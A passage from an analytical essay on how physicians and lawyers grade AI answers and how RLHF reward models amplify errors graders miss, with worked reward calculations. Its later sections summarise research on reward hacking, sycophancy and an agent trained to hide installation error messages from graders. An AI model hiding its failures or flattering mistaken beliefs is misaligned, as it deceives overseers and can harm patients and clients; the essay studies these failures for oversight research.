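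Longer answers don't always score higher. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT at advising on drug therapy, although ChatGPT's answers were more than twice as long. The evaluators recognised ChatGPT's answers in 209 of 210 cases, so a dislike of machine-written advice could have lowered its scores. Two investigators not otherwise involved in the study screened the answers for errors, one reading the physicians' answers and the other ChatGPT's. Each presented the three errors they considered most clinically relevant, so we can't tell from these examples how common errors were.

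### The Med-PaLM ratings

Google's researchers asked physicians more specific questions. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues tested Med-PaLM, a medical language model, on 140 health questions from the public (*Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, 2023). One of nine clinicians rated each answer without knowing whether a model or another clinician had written it. The 2022 preprint lists the 12 questions the raters had to consider, including how the answer related to the scientific consensus and whether it omitted or contained anything it shouldn't.

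Med-PaLM almost matched the clinicians on some of these measures. The raters judged that 92.6 percent of its answers agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.9 percent of the clinicians'. They thought 5.9 percent of Med-PaLM's answers could lead to harm, compared with 5.7 percent of the clinicians'. But although most of Med-PaLM's answers agreed with the consensus overall, the raters found inappropriate or incorrect content in 18.7 percent of its answers and only 1.4 percent of the clinicians'.

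Med-PaLM may make some of its errors because its answers are more complete. Medical tuning reduced the share of answers that omitted important information from 47.6 to 15.3 percent, while the share with inappropriate or incorrect content rose slightly, from 16.1 to 18.7 percent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the tuning taught the model to write more detailed answers, which omit less but leave more room for errors.

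In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) compared answers from the next version, Med-PaLM 2, with answers from physicians. Raters from a pool of 15 physicians saw pairs of answers to 1,066 questions and judged Med-PaLM 2's better on eight of nine criteria. The table gives five of the comparisons, with the share of pairs in which the raters picked each answer.

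| Question to the rater | Med-PaLM 2 | Physician | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which better reflects the consensus? | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Which shows better recall of knowledge? | 80.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Which omits more important information? | 6.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% |
| Which is more likely to cause harm? | 6.7% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| Which has more inaccurate or irrelevant content? | 26.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |

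Physicians' answers did better than the model's only on the last question, which combines inaccuracy with irrelevance and so can't show how many of the model's answers were false. The question about recall favours long answers, because the instructions explained recall as the "mention of a relevant and/or correct fact," and an answer that mentions more facts has more chances to satisfy this. On a smaller set of the same kind of medical questions, the median answer was 794 characters long for Med-PaLM 2 and 337.5 for the physicians. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the model's ratings.

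The raters also considered the physicians' answers more likely to cause harm, even though they found inaccurate or irrelevant content in them less often. They may have decided that leaving out a warning is more dangerous than adding something doubtful. That would be a reasonable judgment, but it depends on noticing what is wrong with the addition.

Comparing answers in pairs also produced a much larger gap than rating them one at a time. On the smaller set, raters who saw a single answer judged that 91.7 percent of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 92.1 percent of the physicians' agreed with the consensus. If the same rates held in the larger set, both answers agreed with it in at least 84 percent of the pairs. But when asked which answer better reflected the consensus, raters called a tie in only 15.3 percent of the pairs. So in most pairs, they preferred one of two answers that would probably both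 have been judged to agree with the consensus if rated alone.

This could mean that comparing answers reveals small differences that separate ratings miss, which is a good reason to compare them. It could also mean that an answer seems to reflect the consensus better because it states more of it. The physicians who wrote the answers had reference materials and no time limit, but Singhal and colleagues describe no such materials for the raters and no separate check of the facts. Researchers still use the method. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, six clinicians in Rwanda graded answers with an adapted version, for about $9 per answer.

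### When physicians look for unsafe advice

Physicians can judge similar answers differently when they have to look for danger. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), fifteen physicians assessed 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions that patients might ask. Ninety-one of the questions came from the same collection that had supplied most of the questions for Med-PaLM.

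The physicians marked each answer as acceptable or problematic, scored it from 1 to 5 and identified what was wrong with the problematic ones. An acceptable answer had to be as good as a written reply from a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty. An answer counted as unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm a patient. Examples in the instructions included advice to drink salty broth during an illness, which could harm a newborn.

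The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43.2 percent for Meta's Llama, and the share of unsafe answers from 5.0 percent for Claude to 13.5 percent for GPT-4o. By contrast, evaluators in the study by Ayers and colleagues gave only 2.6 percent of ChatGPT's replies an average quality rating below acceptable, although that model was about two years older.

The question the graders had to answer may explain much of this difference, but not all of it. The two studies also used different patients' questions and different graders, and an average of three people's ratings is less likely to be extreme than one person's rating. Draelos and colleagues included no answers from physicians. Many short forum replies would probably fail the same test, because it counts missing information and failure to ask about the patient's history as problems.

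A comparison within the study avoids most of these difficulties. The same physicians gave GPT-4o's answers an average score of 3.75 and Llama's 3.38, a statistically significant difference. Yet they found almost the same share of unsafe answers, 13.5 percent for GPT-4o and 13.1 percent for Llama. A developer who collected only the scores would learn that physicians thought GPT-4o's answers were better, but not that they were unsafe about as often as Llama's. The scores still contained some information about safety, since Claude had both the highest average and the fewest unsafe answers.

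Bad writing was the least common problem, so it rarely helped the physicians spot a faulty answer. When a parent asked how to clear mucus from a child's throat, GPT-4o recommended water, warm soup or herbal tea. The reply reads like ordinary home care, but it includes no question about the child's age, and these drinks can be fatal to infants. Answer B has the same kind of fault, because its dose is right for most patients but not for the one in the question.

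Only one physician graded each answer, and nobody checked the verdicts either. A grader could miss a danger or see one where a colleague would not. For example, one physician objected to Llama's advice to eat 500 to 750 fewer calories per day, which another might accept for a healthy adult. Asking graders to look for harm probably leads them to find more of it, including some that is debatable. The percentages therefore measure how often a physician found something unsafe in an answer, and the true share of unsafe answers could be higher or lower.

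### Is a preference for detail a bias?

Medical advice is often correct because of details such as Answer A's statement that the dose depends on kidney function, or a warning that a baby needs different treatment from an older child. One MedArena clinician preferred an answer because it had more detailed instructions, including what to do if the patient had psoriasis. GPT-4o mini classified this as a preference for depth and detail, but the clinician may have been rewarding the answer for suiting more patients. Another clinician, however, complained that an answer was unwieldy and asked for a brief one.

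Detail can also be a sign of knowledge, since a model that knows more about a disease can write more about it and may also make fewer mistakes. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* compared models with clinicians on cases from Kenya. The models' average ratings for following medical guidelines were between 4.25 and 4.72, while the clinicians' was 2.86. The models also scored above 4.25 for accuracy and expert knowledge, against 2.76 for the clinicians. Both groups scored close to the maximum for avoiding demographic bias, so the raters did not give the models much higher marks for everything. If the ratings are right, someone who chose the models' answers for any reason would usually get the more accurate ones.

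This argument is weaker when both answers come from the same model, as they often do in training. Knowledge varies less between two drafts by one model than between two models, so the longer draft is not necessarily better informed. In the comparison by Munnangi and Savage, GPT-5's longer answers scored no better than its shorter ones. A clinician on MedArena who prefers the fuller answer may often be choosing the better model, but a grader with the same preference who compares two drafts from one model may only be choosing the draft that says more.

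A preference for detail is harmful if it leads a grader to choose an answer whose details are wrong. To measure this directly, researchers could collect pairs of correct answers in which one is more detailed, then show clinicians either the original pair or a copy with a false dose in the detailed answer. If far fewer clinicians chose the detailed answer when its dose was false, they would be using detail mainly to decide between answers they had good reason to trust. If almost as many chose it, they would be rewarding the error along with the detail. None of these studies made that comparison.

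## Why legal answers are hard to grade

A lawyer grading a long answer is as short of time as a physician, and most of what needs checking is in other documents. Legal answers rely on authorities, the statutes and court decisions that settle a question, and usually cite them by name. A citation should make an answer easier to verify, but it also makes the answer seem well researched to a lawyer who hasn't read the source.

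### Five checks on one citation

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues, lists mistakes in answers from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a tool for legal questions. According to one answer, the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a 2007 case about the online virtual world Second Life, recognised users' full intellectual property protection for the digital content they created or owned there. The case is real, and the words about full protection appear on the third page of the decision. But the court was describing an announcement by Linden, the defendant, and took no such position itself.

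A lawyer has five things to check before relying on a citation like this. The last concerns controlling authority, a statute or decision that the court must follow.

| What to check | How to check it | What a quick reading of the answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | Look up the citation | Very little, since an invented citation can look normal |
| It holds what the answer claims | Read the decision | Only a claim that sounds legally odd |
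| It is still good law | Use a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing or overruling the case | At most, that the case is old |
| It applies in this jurisdiction | Compare the court with the one that would hear the dispute | Often enough, since a citation usually indicates the court |
| No controlling authority is missing | Search independently | Only an omission the lawyer already knows about |

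The sentence about *Bragg* passes the existence check. A lawyer who then searched the decision for the phrase about intellectual property would find almost the same words and might stop there. The lawyer would have to read the surrounding text to learn that those words describe the company's announcement. The citation shows that the decision comes from a federal trial court, which other courts don't have to follow.

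Lawyers can catch some errors without looking anything up. One answer claimed that *Davis v. State* had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*. An American lawyer might notice the mistake at once, because *Millbrook* is a US Supreme Court decision and a state court can't reverse it. But when another answer claimed that a court had not mentioned an earlier case called *The Hesper*, nothing about the claim sounded wrong. Anyone who opened the decision could see that the court had expressly relied on that case.

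If an answer cites six cases, the lawyer has to check whether each one exists, what it held, whether it is still good law and which jurisdiction it comes from, then search once for relevant authority the answer left out. At three minutes each, the time assumed earlier for a medical lookup, these 25 checks would take 75 minutes and cost about $131 at Mercor's average rate. They could take longer, because three minutes is rarely enough to read a court decision.

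UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent for legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. The rates come from the 2025 journal version of the study by Magesh and colleagues, and current tools may do better. Retrieval makes it more likely that a cited case exists, but a tool can still misdescribe a real case, as the *Bragg* answer shows. A grader who only confirms that the cases exist would miss such errors.

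### When lawyers file invented citations

Some lawyers don't even check that the cases they cite exist. On 6 May 2026, in *Gregoire v. Board of Trustees of SF BART*, a federal court in California sanctioned a lawyer over a filing that cited an invented case. The lawyer had to pay $1,000, take further legal training and send the order to the client and the bar. *Gregoire* appears in legal scholar Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI hallucinations.

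The database has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* reports more than 1,300 by April 2026, and Vaquill, a legal software vendor, gives the total on 10 October 2026 as 2,184. Law360 Canada counted 211 non-existent cases in 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026. Courts found or presumed AI involvement in 82 of those decisions.

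Many of the people who filed these citations were not lawyers. Charlotin also records litigants who represent themselves, such as the plaintiff in a Florida case from January 2026. The blog American Legal Blogger reports that licensed attorneys were involved in 496 of 1,598 cases (31 percent) by 9 June 2026. The figure is rough, but it suggests that the full count greatly overstates how often lawyers were responsible.

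These filings are evidence that some professionals skip the easiest check even when their names are on the document. They don't show how often this happens, because no one knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, and courts record only the errors that someone catches. They are also weak evidence about paid graders. A lawyer drafting a filing wants to finish it, whereas a grader's job is to find faults. But a lawyer can expect an opponent to check the filing and a judge to punish invented cases, and a grader may expect neither.

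The records probably undercount the subtler errors. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, notes that Charlotin's categories also include false quotations, misrepresented cases and cases that a later court has overturned. An opponent can show that a case doesn't exist by failing to find it, but has to read a real case to show that a filing misdescribes it. UNC Law Library describes a new American court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who confirms both may still have missed a controlling case.

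### Three attorneys on every sentence

Lawyers find many more errors when a task requires them to judge every sentence. In *FindTheFlaws*, the collection that includes Adversarial MedQA, Recchia and colleagues also had attorneys review arguments about contract and evidence law. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote two arguments for each of ten questions adapted from a guide to the American bar exam, one for the right answer and one for the wrong one. The arguments therefore contain far more errors than ordinary answers would.

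Six licensed US attorneys took part, three for each field. They marked sentences that were illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong, and explained why. The project's reviewers often consulted the internet and sometimes asked colleagues.

| Attorneys who objected | Contract-law sentences | Evidence-law sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 119 | 104 |
| One | 45 | 58 |
| Two or three | 104 | 92 |
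| Total | 268 | 254 |

Recchia and colleagues treated a sentence as flawed if at least two of the three attorneys objected, and as ambiguous if only one did. A lone objection may point to an error that the others missed or to an honest difference of opinion, as with the doctors' disagreements over surgical arguments. It may also be a misreading of a correct sentence. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't include errors that all three attorneys missed.

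We can still estimate a range for the share of flawed sentences that the average attorney catches. For the legal sentences, Recchia and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for three or more graders, of 0.518. If they calculated it over both fields together, all three attorneys must have objected to about 119 sentences, and exactly two to about 77. If the objections shared by two or three attorneys were all correct and the lone objections were all mistaken, the average attorney caught 87 percent of the flawed sentences. If the lone objections were also correct, the average attorney caught only 68 percent. Any errors that all three missed would lower both figures.

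In the same reconstruction, when either of two attorneys objected to a sentence, the other accepted it about 45 percent of the time. The figure was 44 percent for the two doctors who reviewed surgical arguments in the same project. So there is no sign that lawyers disagree more than doctors when both have time to examine each sentence.

Lawyers who object to the same sentence may see different errors in it. Another expert later reviewed the legal arguments and objected to 81.6 percent of the 196 sentences that most of the attorneys had marked as flawed. The expert wrongly objected to fewer than 4 percent of the sentences that all the attorneys had accepted. But the expert described the same error as the attorneys in only 58.7 percent of the flawed sentences. A Claude model judged whether the descriptions matched, and it may have rejected some that differed mainly in wording. If some mismatches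 were real, lawyers can agree that an answer is bad but disagree about what needs to change.

### Experts who agree on a score

Most graders don't comment on every sentence. In a simpler test for *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave three legal experts brief instructions and had them independently score 50 answers from 0 to 10. The questions came from law exams at the University of Zurich. All three experts had a Swiss master's degree in law and had finished or were working on a doctorate.

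The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.70, a weighted kappa of 0.49 and a mean gap of 1.95 points. The correlation is higher than the kappa partly because it isn't affected by differences in strictness. If one expert gives three answers 4, 6 and 8 points and another gives them 2, 4 and 6, their scores correlate perfectly despite a two-point gap on every answer. Weighted kappa treats these gaps as disagreement and gives large gaps more weight than small ones.

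A consistent difference in strictness does little harm if each expert compares pairs of answers, because a strict expert and a lenient one would still prefer the same answer. But a gap of almost two points matters if a developer pools scores from different experts, because an answer that gets 7 points from a strict expert may be better than one that gets 8 from a lenient expert.

Lawyers can agree on a grade and all be wrong, like the physicians who all miss the dose in answer B. Checking can even reduce agreement. If three lawyers grade the answer about *Bragg* and only one reads the decision, agreement falls because that lawyer's grade becomes more accurate. For example, the two who did not read the decision might give the answer 8 points and the one who did might give it 3, for an average of 6.3. A developer who discards unusual scores to improve agreement would discard the only grade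 from a lawyer who checked.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the experts. They had three judge models score each answer and kept the lowest score. They then checked whether this score or one expert's score was closer to the average of the other two experts' scores. The models' score was closer for 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert it was compared with. Fan and colleagues conclude that replacing the experts with the models is statistically justified. The result shows that the models predict the experts' grades well, but a model can do so while sharing the experts' mistakes. Instructing the judge models to penalise false statutory citations and follow professors' model answers gives some protection against this.

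### Splitting an answer into legal points

Lawyers who review each other's work often judge it in parts rather than as a whole. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they do it. One compares each sentence with the corresponding part of the contract. Another identifies what the answer should include, so if there are five exceptions, the lawyer checks for all five. A third searches the contract for keywords to find anything the answer left out, then scrolls through the whole document again.

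LeMAJ copies this process. A language model divides an answer into statements, called legal data points, and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It also lists important points that the answer omitted. In one example, an answer about payment terms correctly gave the customer 45 days to pay an invoice but omitted the supplier's right to suspend its services if the customer pays late. Lawyers can also label the points themselves.

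Two legal experts assessed 150 answers about contracts in two ways, once on a five-point scale for the whole answer and once by judging each point separately, to test whether the second method helps lawyers agree. Judging each point separately raised the share of answers on which they agreed about correctness from 77 to 88 percent (115 to 132 answers). Agreement about relevance rose from 53 to 54 percent, a difference of one answer. The relevance score also counts omissions, so dividing the answers into points did almost nothing to help the experts agree on what the answers should have included.

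Even the improvement on correctness is hard to interpret. Enguehard and colleagues say that typically more than 90 percent of answers are fully correct. Two graders who each picked 90 percent of the answers at random and marked them fully correct would agree on at least 81 percent. The experiment also changed the scoring method along with the division into points, so either change could have caused the improvement. Some of the researchers work for Robin AI, the company that developed LeMAJ with Amazon Web Services, and they present a commercial use for it.

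Contract questions are also easier to verify than questions about case law. The lawyer has the relevant facts open in one document and usually doesn't need to check whether a later court has overruled it. If LeMAJ split up the answer about *Bragg*, the false claim would become a separate point, but the lawyer would still have to read the decision to know it was false.

Enguehard and colleagues propose using the automated version to decide which answers lawyers need to review. They estimate that this would cut review time by up to half on the company's own data and by up to 30 percent on public data. It would save time because lawyers would not read the other answers, so any errors the judge model missed in those answers would remain.

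### Using court judgments as rubrics

Another way to reduce the work is to start from a case that a court has already decided. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) describes LEGIT, a collection of 24,406 Korean judgments that a language model converted into trees of legal issues. In one case, the main issue is whether an insurer must pay after a death. This depends on whether a sudden, fortuitous and external accident caused the death. Whether the accident was external depends on whether the person choked or died of an existing illness.

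Graders use the tree as a rubric. A model receives the facts and predicts the court's order, and graders check whether its answer raised each issue and reached the court's conclusion on it. The answer can earn up to ten points: five for the correct order, two for raising the issues and three for deciding them correctly.

Seven licensed Korean lawyers, divided into two groups, graded answers to 44 problems containing 300 issues. The groups' scores agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, which is interpreted much like kappa. The work took 12.78 hours in total, or about 77 seconds per issue for each group. At the lawyers' pay of about $187 an hour, having one group grade one answer cost about $27.

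The lawyers could work this quickly because the court had already done the legal research. They had its conclusion on every issue and only had to decide whether the answer matched. The high alpha therefore shows that they could apply an answer key consistently. The scoring may also explain much of the agreement, since half the points depend on whether the answer predicted the right order.

The experiment doesn't show how much the rubric improved agreement among lawyers, because they didn't also give each answer an overall score. Lee and colleagues made that comparison only with judge models, whose scores agreed more when they used the issue trees than when they gave a single score from 0 to 10. The lawyers were also stricter than the judge models, which sometimes accepted a legal concept that was only similar to the correct one.

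LEGIT doesn't check citations because many cases can support the same legal rule, which makes an answer key hard to write. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers associated with one rule about debtors who transfer property to the detriment of their creditors, but each judgment cites only one or two of them. A grader who accepted only the cases in the judgment would mark many valid citations wrong. Accepting others would require verifying each one, which wasn't feasible because Korean judgments aren't freely available to the public.

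Brazil's bar exam lists several provisions that examiners can accept. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025) gives a criminal law example in which one part of the question is worth 0.65 points, with 0.10 for citing a suitable provision and the rest for the legal reasoning. In their experiment, Pires and colleagues told the judge model to award the reasoning points for a coherent argument even if it cited the wrong provision. An answer could therefore cite the wrong law and still get about 85 percent of the points for that part. This may be reasonable in an exam that tests reasoning, but training a model on such scores would only weakly reward it for citing the right law.

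Lee and colleagues trained a small version of Google's Gemma on their scores, using a judge model to apply the issue trees. The trained model predicted more court orders correctly and reached more correct conclusions on individual issues, but it raised fewer of the issues that the court had considered. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid uncertain issues, because a mistake on one could lead to the wrong conclusion on a larger one.

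The reward in this experiment came from comparing answers with court judgments. Lawyers who choose between two answers usually have no court judgment to compare them with, so the gains in accuracy may not carry over to training on lawyers' preferences. None of these legal studies trained a reward model on such preferences and then measured the accuracy of the resulting answers.

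## How a reward model turns missed errors into a preference for them

More graders will choose answer B, which contains the wrong dose, only if they miss the error and also like something else about B, such as its headings, its advice on allergies or its assured tone. If everyone who missed the error chose between A and B at random, the few graders who noticed it would still give A the majority.

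### When the wrong answer wins

Suppose that graders who notice the wrong dose choose B 5 percent of the time, because a few of them think the rest of the answer makes up for it. Graders who miss it choose B 70 percent of the time. If *q* is the detection rate, the probability that B wins a comparison is

$$P(B \succ A) = 0.05q + 0.70(1 - q)$$

A detection rate of 20 percent is close to the figure worked out in "What an expert can check in the time allowed" for a grader who looks up two of 30 claims. B then wins 57 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a difference in reward of

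$$r(B) - r(A) = \ln\frac{0.57}{0.43} \approx 0.28$$

These inputs are illustrative. The 70 percent stands for the preference for fuller answers that physicians showed in some comparisons, but the size of that preference for a pair like this is unknown.

A and B break even when the detection rate *q* is about 31 percent. Above that, the reward model learns to prefer A, even if most graders still miss the error. The break-even rate depends on how often graders who miss the error choose B. It would fall to 18 percent if they chose B 60 percent of the time and rise to 40 percent if they chose it 80 percent of the time.

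### Why more graders of the same kind don't help

Some grading errors are random and favour either answer equally often. Suppose every grader can spot the wrong dose, but 40 percent of the choices are careless clicks split evenly between A and B. B then wins 23 percent of the time. The careless clicks shrink A's advantage in reward from 2.94 to 1.21 but can't reverse it. Collecting more comparisons gives the developer a better estimate of this smaller advantage, which still favours the correct answer.

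Missing the dose is a systematic error because it always moves choices towards B. With 100 comparisons, the estimated gap of 0.28 has a standard error of about 0.20, so the developer might still conclude by chance that graders prefer A. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.02, and the developer can be practically certain that graders prefer B.

Majority voting makes the mistake more common. A single grader chooses B 57 percent of the time, a majority of 11 independent graders 68 percent, and a majority of 101 graders 92 percent. Training the reward model on the verdicts of 11-person panels would increase the gap in B's favour from 0.28 to 0.77.

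Different graders could reverse the reward model's preference. If pharmacists noticed the dose 80 percent of the time, they would need to supply only about 18 percent of the comparisons for A to score as well as B. This works only if the developer keeps their choices as separate data rather than taking a majority vote. One pharmacist on a panel of five would usually be outvoted, as would the one lawyer who read the *Bragg* decision on a panel with two who hadn't.

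### How training amplifies the gap

A reward gap of 0.28 means that graders are almost evenly split, but the trained policy need not be. If training reached its optimum, the probability of each answer *y* would be proportional to its starting probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here β is the coefficient of the KL penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula, with 1/β in place of β, to study why models become more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief.

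Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model writes A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, so the odds of B are 1 to 4. Training multiplies those odds by e^2.82, or about 16.8, which raises them to about 4.2 to 1. The trained policy writes B 81 percent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other detection rates.

| Detection rate | B wins | Reward gap in B's favour | B's share after training |
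|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 0.85 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 63.5% | 0.55 | 98% |
| 20% | 57.0% | 0.28 | 81% |
| 30% | 50.5% | 0.02 | 23% |
| 40% | 44.0% | −0.24 | 2% |

When the detection rate rises from 20 to 40 percent, B's share of graders' choices falls by only 13 percentage points, but its share of the policy's answers falls from 81 to 2 percent. Training amplifies graders' small preference in either direction, so modest improvements in checking can greatly change the policy's answers near the break-even point.

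The result also depends on β. The policy would write B 51 percent of the time with β at 0.2, but only 25 percent with β at 1. Real training usually stops before reaching the optimum, and a real policy has far more than two answers to choose from.

Some developers use a reward model more simply, by having the starting model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. The size of the reward gap between A and B then makes no difference. If B always scores higher than A and the starting model writes B 20 percent of the time, the highest-scoring of four answers is a B 59 percent of the time, and the highest-scoring of 16 is a B 97 percent of the time.

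Errors that nearly everyone catches have the opposite effect. Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak training pressure, the average of the log-odds determines whether flawed answers become more or less common, so a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose a flawed answer can be written in ten ways. Nine of them beat the correct answer 57 percent of the time, and graders reject the tenth 99 times out of 100. The average log-odds is −0.21, so light training would make flawed answers less common overall. Heavier training would not have that effect. At a β of 0.1, the policy would drop the tenth version and write the other nine more often, because graders tend to miss those errors.

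### What the reward model gives credit for

The reward model scores new answers to new questions using only their text. Suppose there is also an answer C, which is as full and confident as B but gives the right dose. Graders find nothing wrong with C and choose it over A 70 percent of the time.

A reward model that can recognise the wrong dose can fit both sets of choices. It adds 0.85 for the fuller style and subtracts 0.57 for the wrong dose, which leaves B 0.28 ahead of A. If the starting model writes A 70 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 10 percent, then with the same β of 0.1 the trained policy writes C 99 percent of the time and B less than 1 percent. Training almost eliminates the errors even though graders missed most of them, because the policy can write a full answer without the error.

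A reward model that can't recognise the wrong dose has to give B and C the same reward. If half of the comparisons pair A with B and half pair it with C, the fuller answer wins 63.5 percent of the time, so its reward is 0.55 higher than A's. After training, A almost disappears, while B and C keep their original ratio of two to one. The policy then gives the wrong dose in 66 percent of its answers, up from 20 percent.

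In this second case, errors spread because they come with the headings, extra advice and assured tone that the reward model scores highly, not because it rewards the errors themselves.

Reward models start as copies of language models, which know a good deal of medicine, so they may well recognise some wrong doses. But missed errors weaken the training signal to penalise them. If every grader had noticed the dose in B, the penalty that fits their choices would be 3.79 instead of 0.57. A small penalty is harder to learn from a limited number of pairs, especially when each topic has its own doses and the same headings appear across topics.

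### Tests of reward models on subtle errors

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick out an accurate answer. For each of 475 questions from real users, a reward model scores four answers, only one of which is accurate. Some inaccurate answers contain natural errors, and others come from models told to make subtle factual mistakes. Choosing at random would succeed 25 percent of the time. The 21 leading reward models and judge models in the overall ranking succeeded on 67.4 to 87.2 percent of these questions. Even the best one therefore scored an inaccurate answer highest about one time in eight.

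These models clearly respond to accuracy as well as style. But the test probably leaves out the hardest errors, because Malik and colleagues kept an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. The questions are also general, and most don't require specialist knowledge.

Evidence from medicine is more mixed. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests reward models that score each step of a medical argument separately, and covers 14 types of error. It reports that on redundant reasoning, a much milder fault than a wrong dose, a model called Med-PRM-Reward flagged 80.7 percent of the faulty steps but also 59.3 percent of the correct ones. If one step in ten were faulty, about 87 percent of the steps it flagged would be correct. Using such scores as a reward would therefore penalise many sound statements along with the errors.

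A closer test of the running example would give a reward model two copies of the same medical answer that differ only in one dose, so that length and tone couldn't affect the result. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) uses such edits to test graders of medical answers. A language model changes one dose or one interval to a value that could plausibly harm a patient who followed it, and leaves everything else unchanged.

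Reward models can also exaggerate graders' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares the choices people and reward models make between pairs of answers generated to differ in a particular feature. The mismatch exceeded 50 percent for jargon and for vague statements, which the reward models favoured more than people did, but was only about 15 percent for structure, such as lists. Removing graders' own bias towards jargon might therefore not stop a reward model from favouring it.

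Shapira and colleagues tested a related fault, agreement with a user's false belief. They wrote questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, then generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement with the mistake became more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. They conjecture, but did not test, that the fault is worse when the person asking the question also grades the answers, as clinicians do on MedArena. A doctor who believes that the ordinary dose is safe for this patient would miss the error in B and might also mark A down for disagreeing.

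They propose penalizing the fault itself. In the two-answer example, the penalty must be at least 0.28, equal to the gap, to keep B from becoming more common. But the developer would need a reliable way to tell which answers contain a wrong dose, and the graders' choices don't provide one.

### When graders see only part of what matters

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF with graders who lack some of the relevant facts. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the grader reads only a log. The agent can hide the error message from a failed installation. If graders take the absence of an error message as a good sign, training teaches the agent to hide its errors.

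The analysis compares the true value of a model's work with the value graders estimate from what they can see. The overestimation error is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the estimate falls short. If answer B is worth 3 points out of 10 and graders estimate its value at 8, its overestimation error is 5.

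A policy shows **deceptive inflation** relative to another if its average overestimation error is higher and its work also looks better to graders, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Suppose graders correctly value A at 7 points but overrate B at 8. A policy that always writes B then shows deceptive inflation relative to one that always writes A.

A policy shows **overjustification**, the opposite problem, if its average underestimation error is lower than another policy's but its work is worth less. Suppose graders give A only 5 points because it is short, though it is worth more than 6. They accurately give 6 points to a longer version that explains every step of the dose calculation, but that version is worth less than A because a busy doctor has more to read.

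The main theorem compares the policy that graders rate highest with the policy that is truly best, in cases where neither is best by both measures. The graders' favourite looks better but is worth less, so they must overrate it by more on average than the truly best policy. This requires more overestimation (deceptive inflation), less underestimation (overjustification), or both. Lang and colleagues add that DPO has the same problem.

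Several of the theorem's assumptions fit a hurried physician. It assumes that graders form a belief about what they can't see, then choose between answers by expected value, following the Bradley–Terry model. A physician who assumes an unchecked dose is probably right does much the same. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons, so the problems it identifies don't come from a shortage of data.

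The theorem's worst-fitting assumption is that the situation completely determines what graders see. A physician may look up the dose in one answer and not in the next, so the same answer can produce different observations. The theorem doesn't cover this case, although the calculation with a 20 percent detection rate gives a similar result.

Graders in this model also don't know how the policy behaves. If they knew exactly how often it made each kind of mistake, and reasoned perfectly, their estimates would be right on average even without checking. In the example, they would mark down every unchecked dose for a patient with reduced kidney function by the right amount. Real graders may learn something about which mistakes a policy tends to make, but those tendencies change during training.

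If nobody ever observes a fact, no analysis of graders' choices can recover how much they care about it. But physicians who are short of time can still look up a dose, and some do. If they recorded which claims they had looked up, the developer could separate their choices from the rest and learn that informed graders almost always reject B. Lang and colleagues tried a version of this idea in four small simulations by giving the learning algorithm information about what the grader could see and believed. The algorithm found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary RLHF found it in none.

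### An experiment with people

Wen and colleagues tested the whole process, from a flawed reward to people's judgments of the trained model. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, one model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters.

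For the reading task, the researchers trained with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five Upwork freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, evaluated answers in the reading task. They had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students evaluated the programs and had ten minutes for each. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after training, and both earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted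 as correct.

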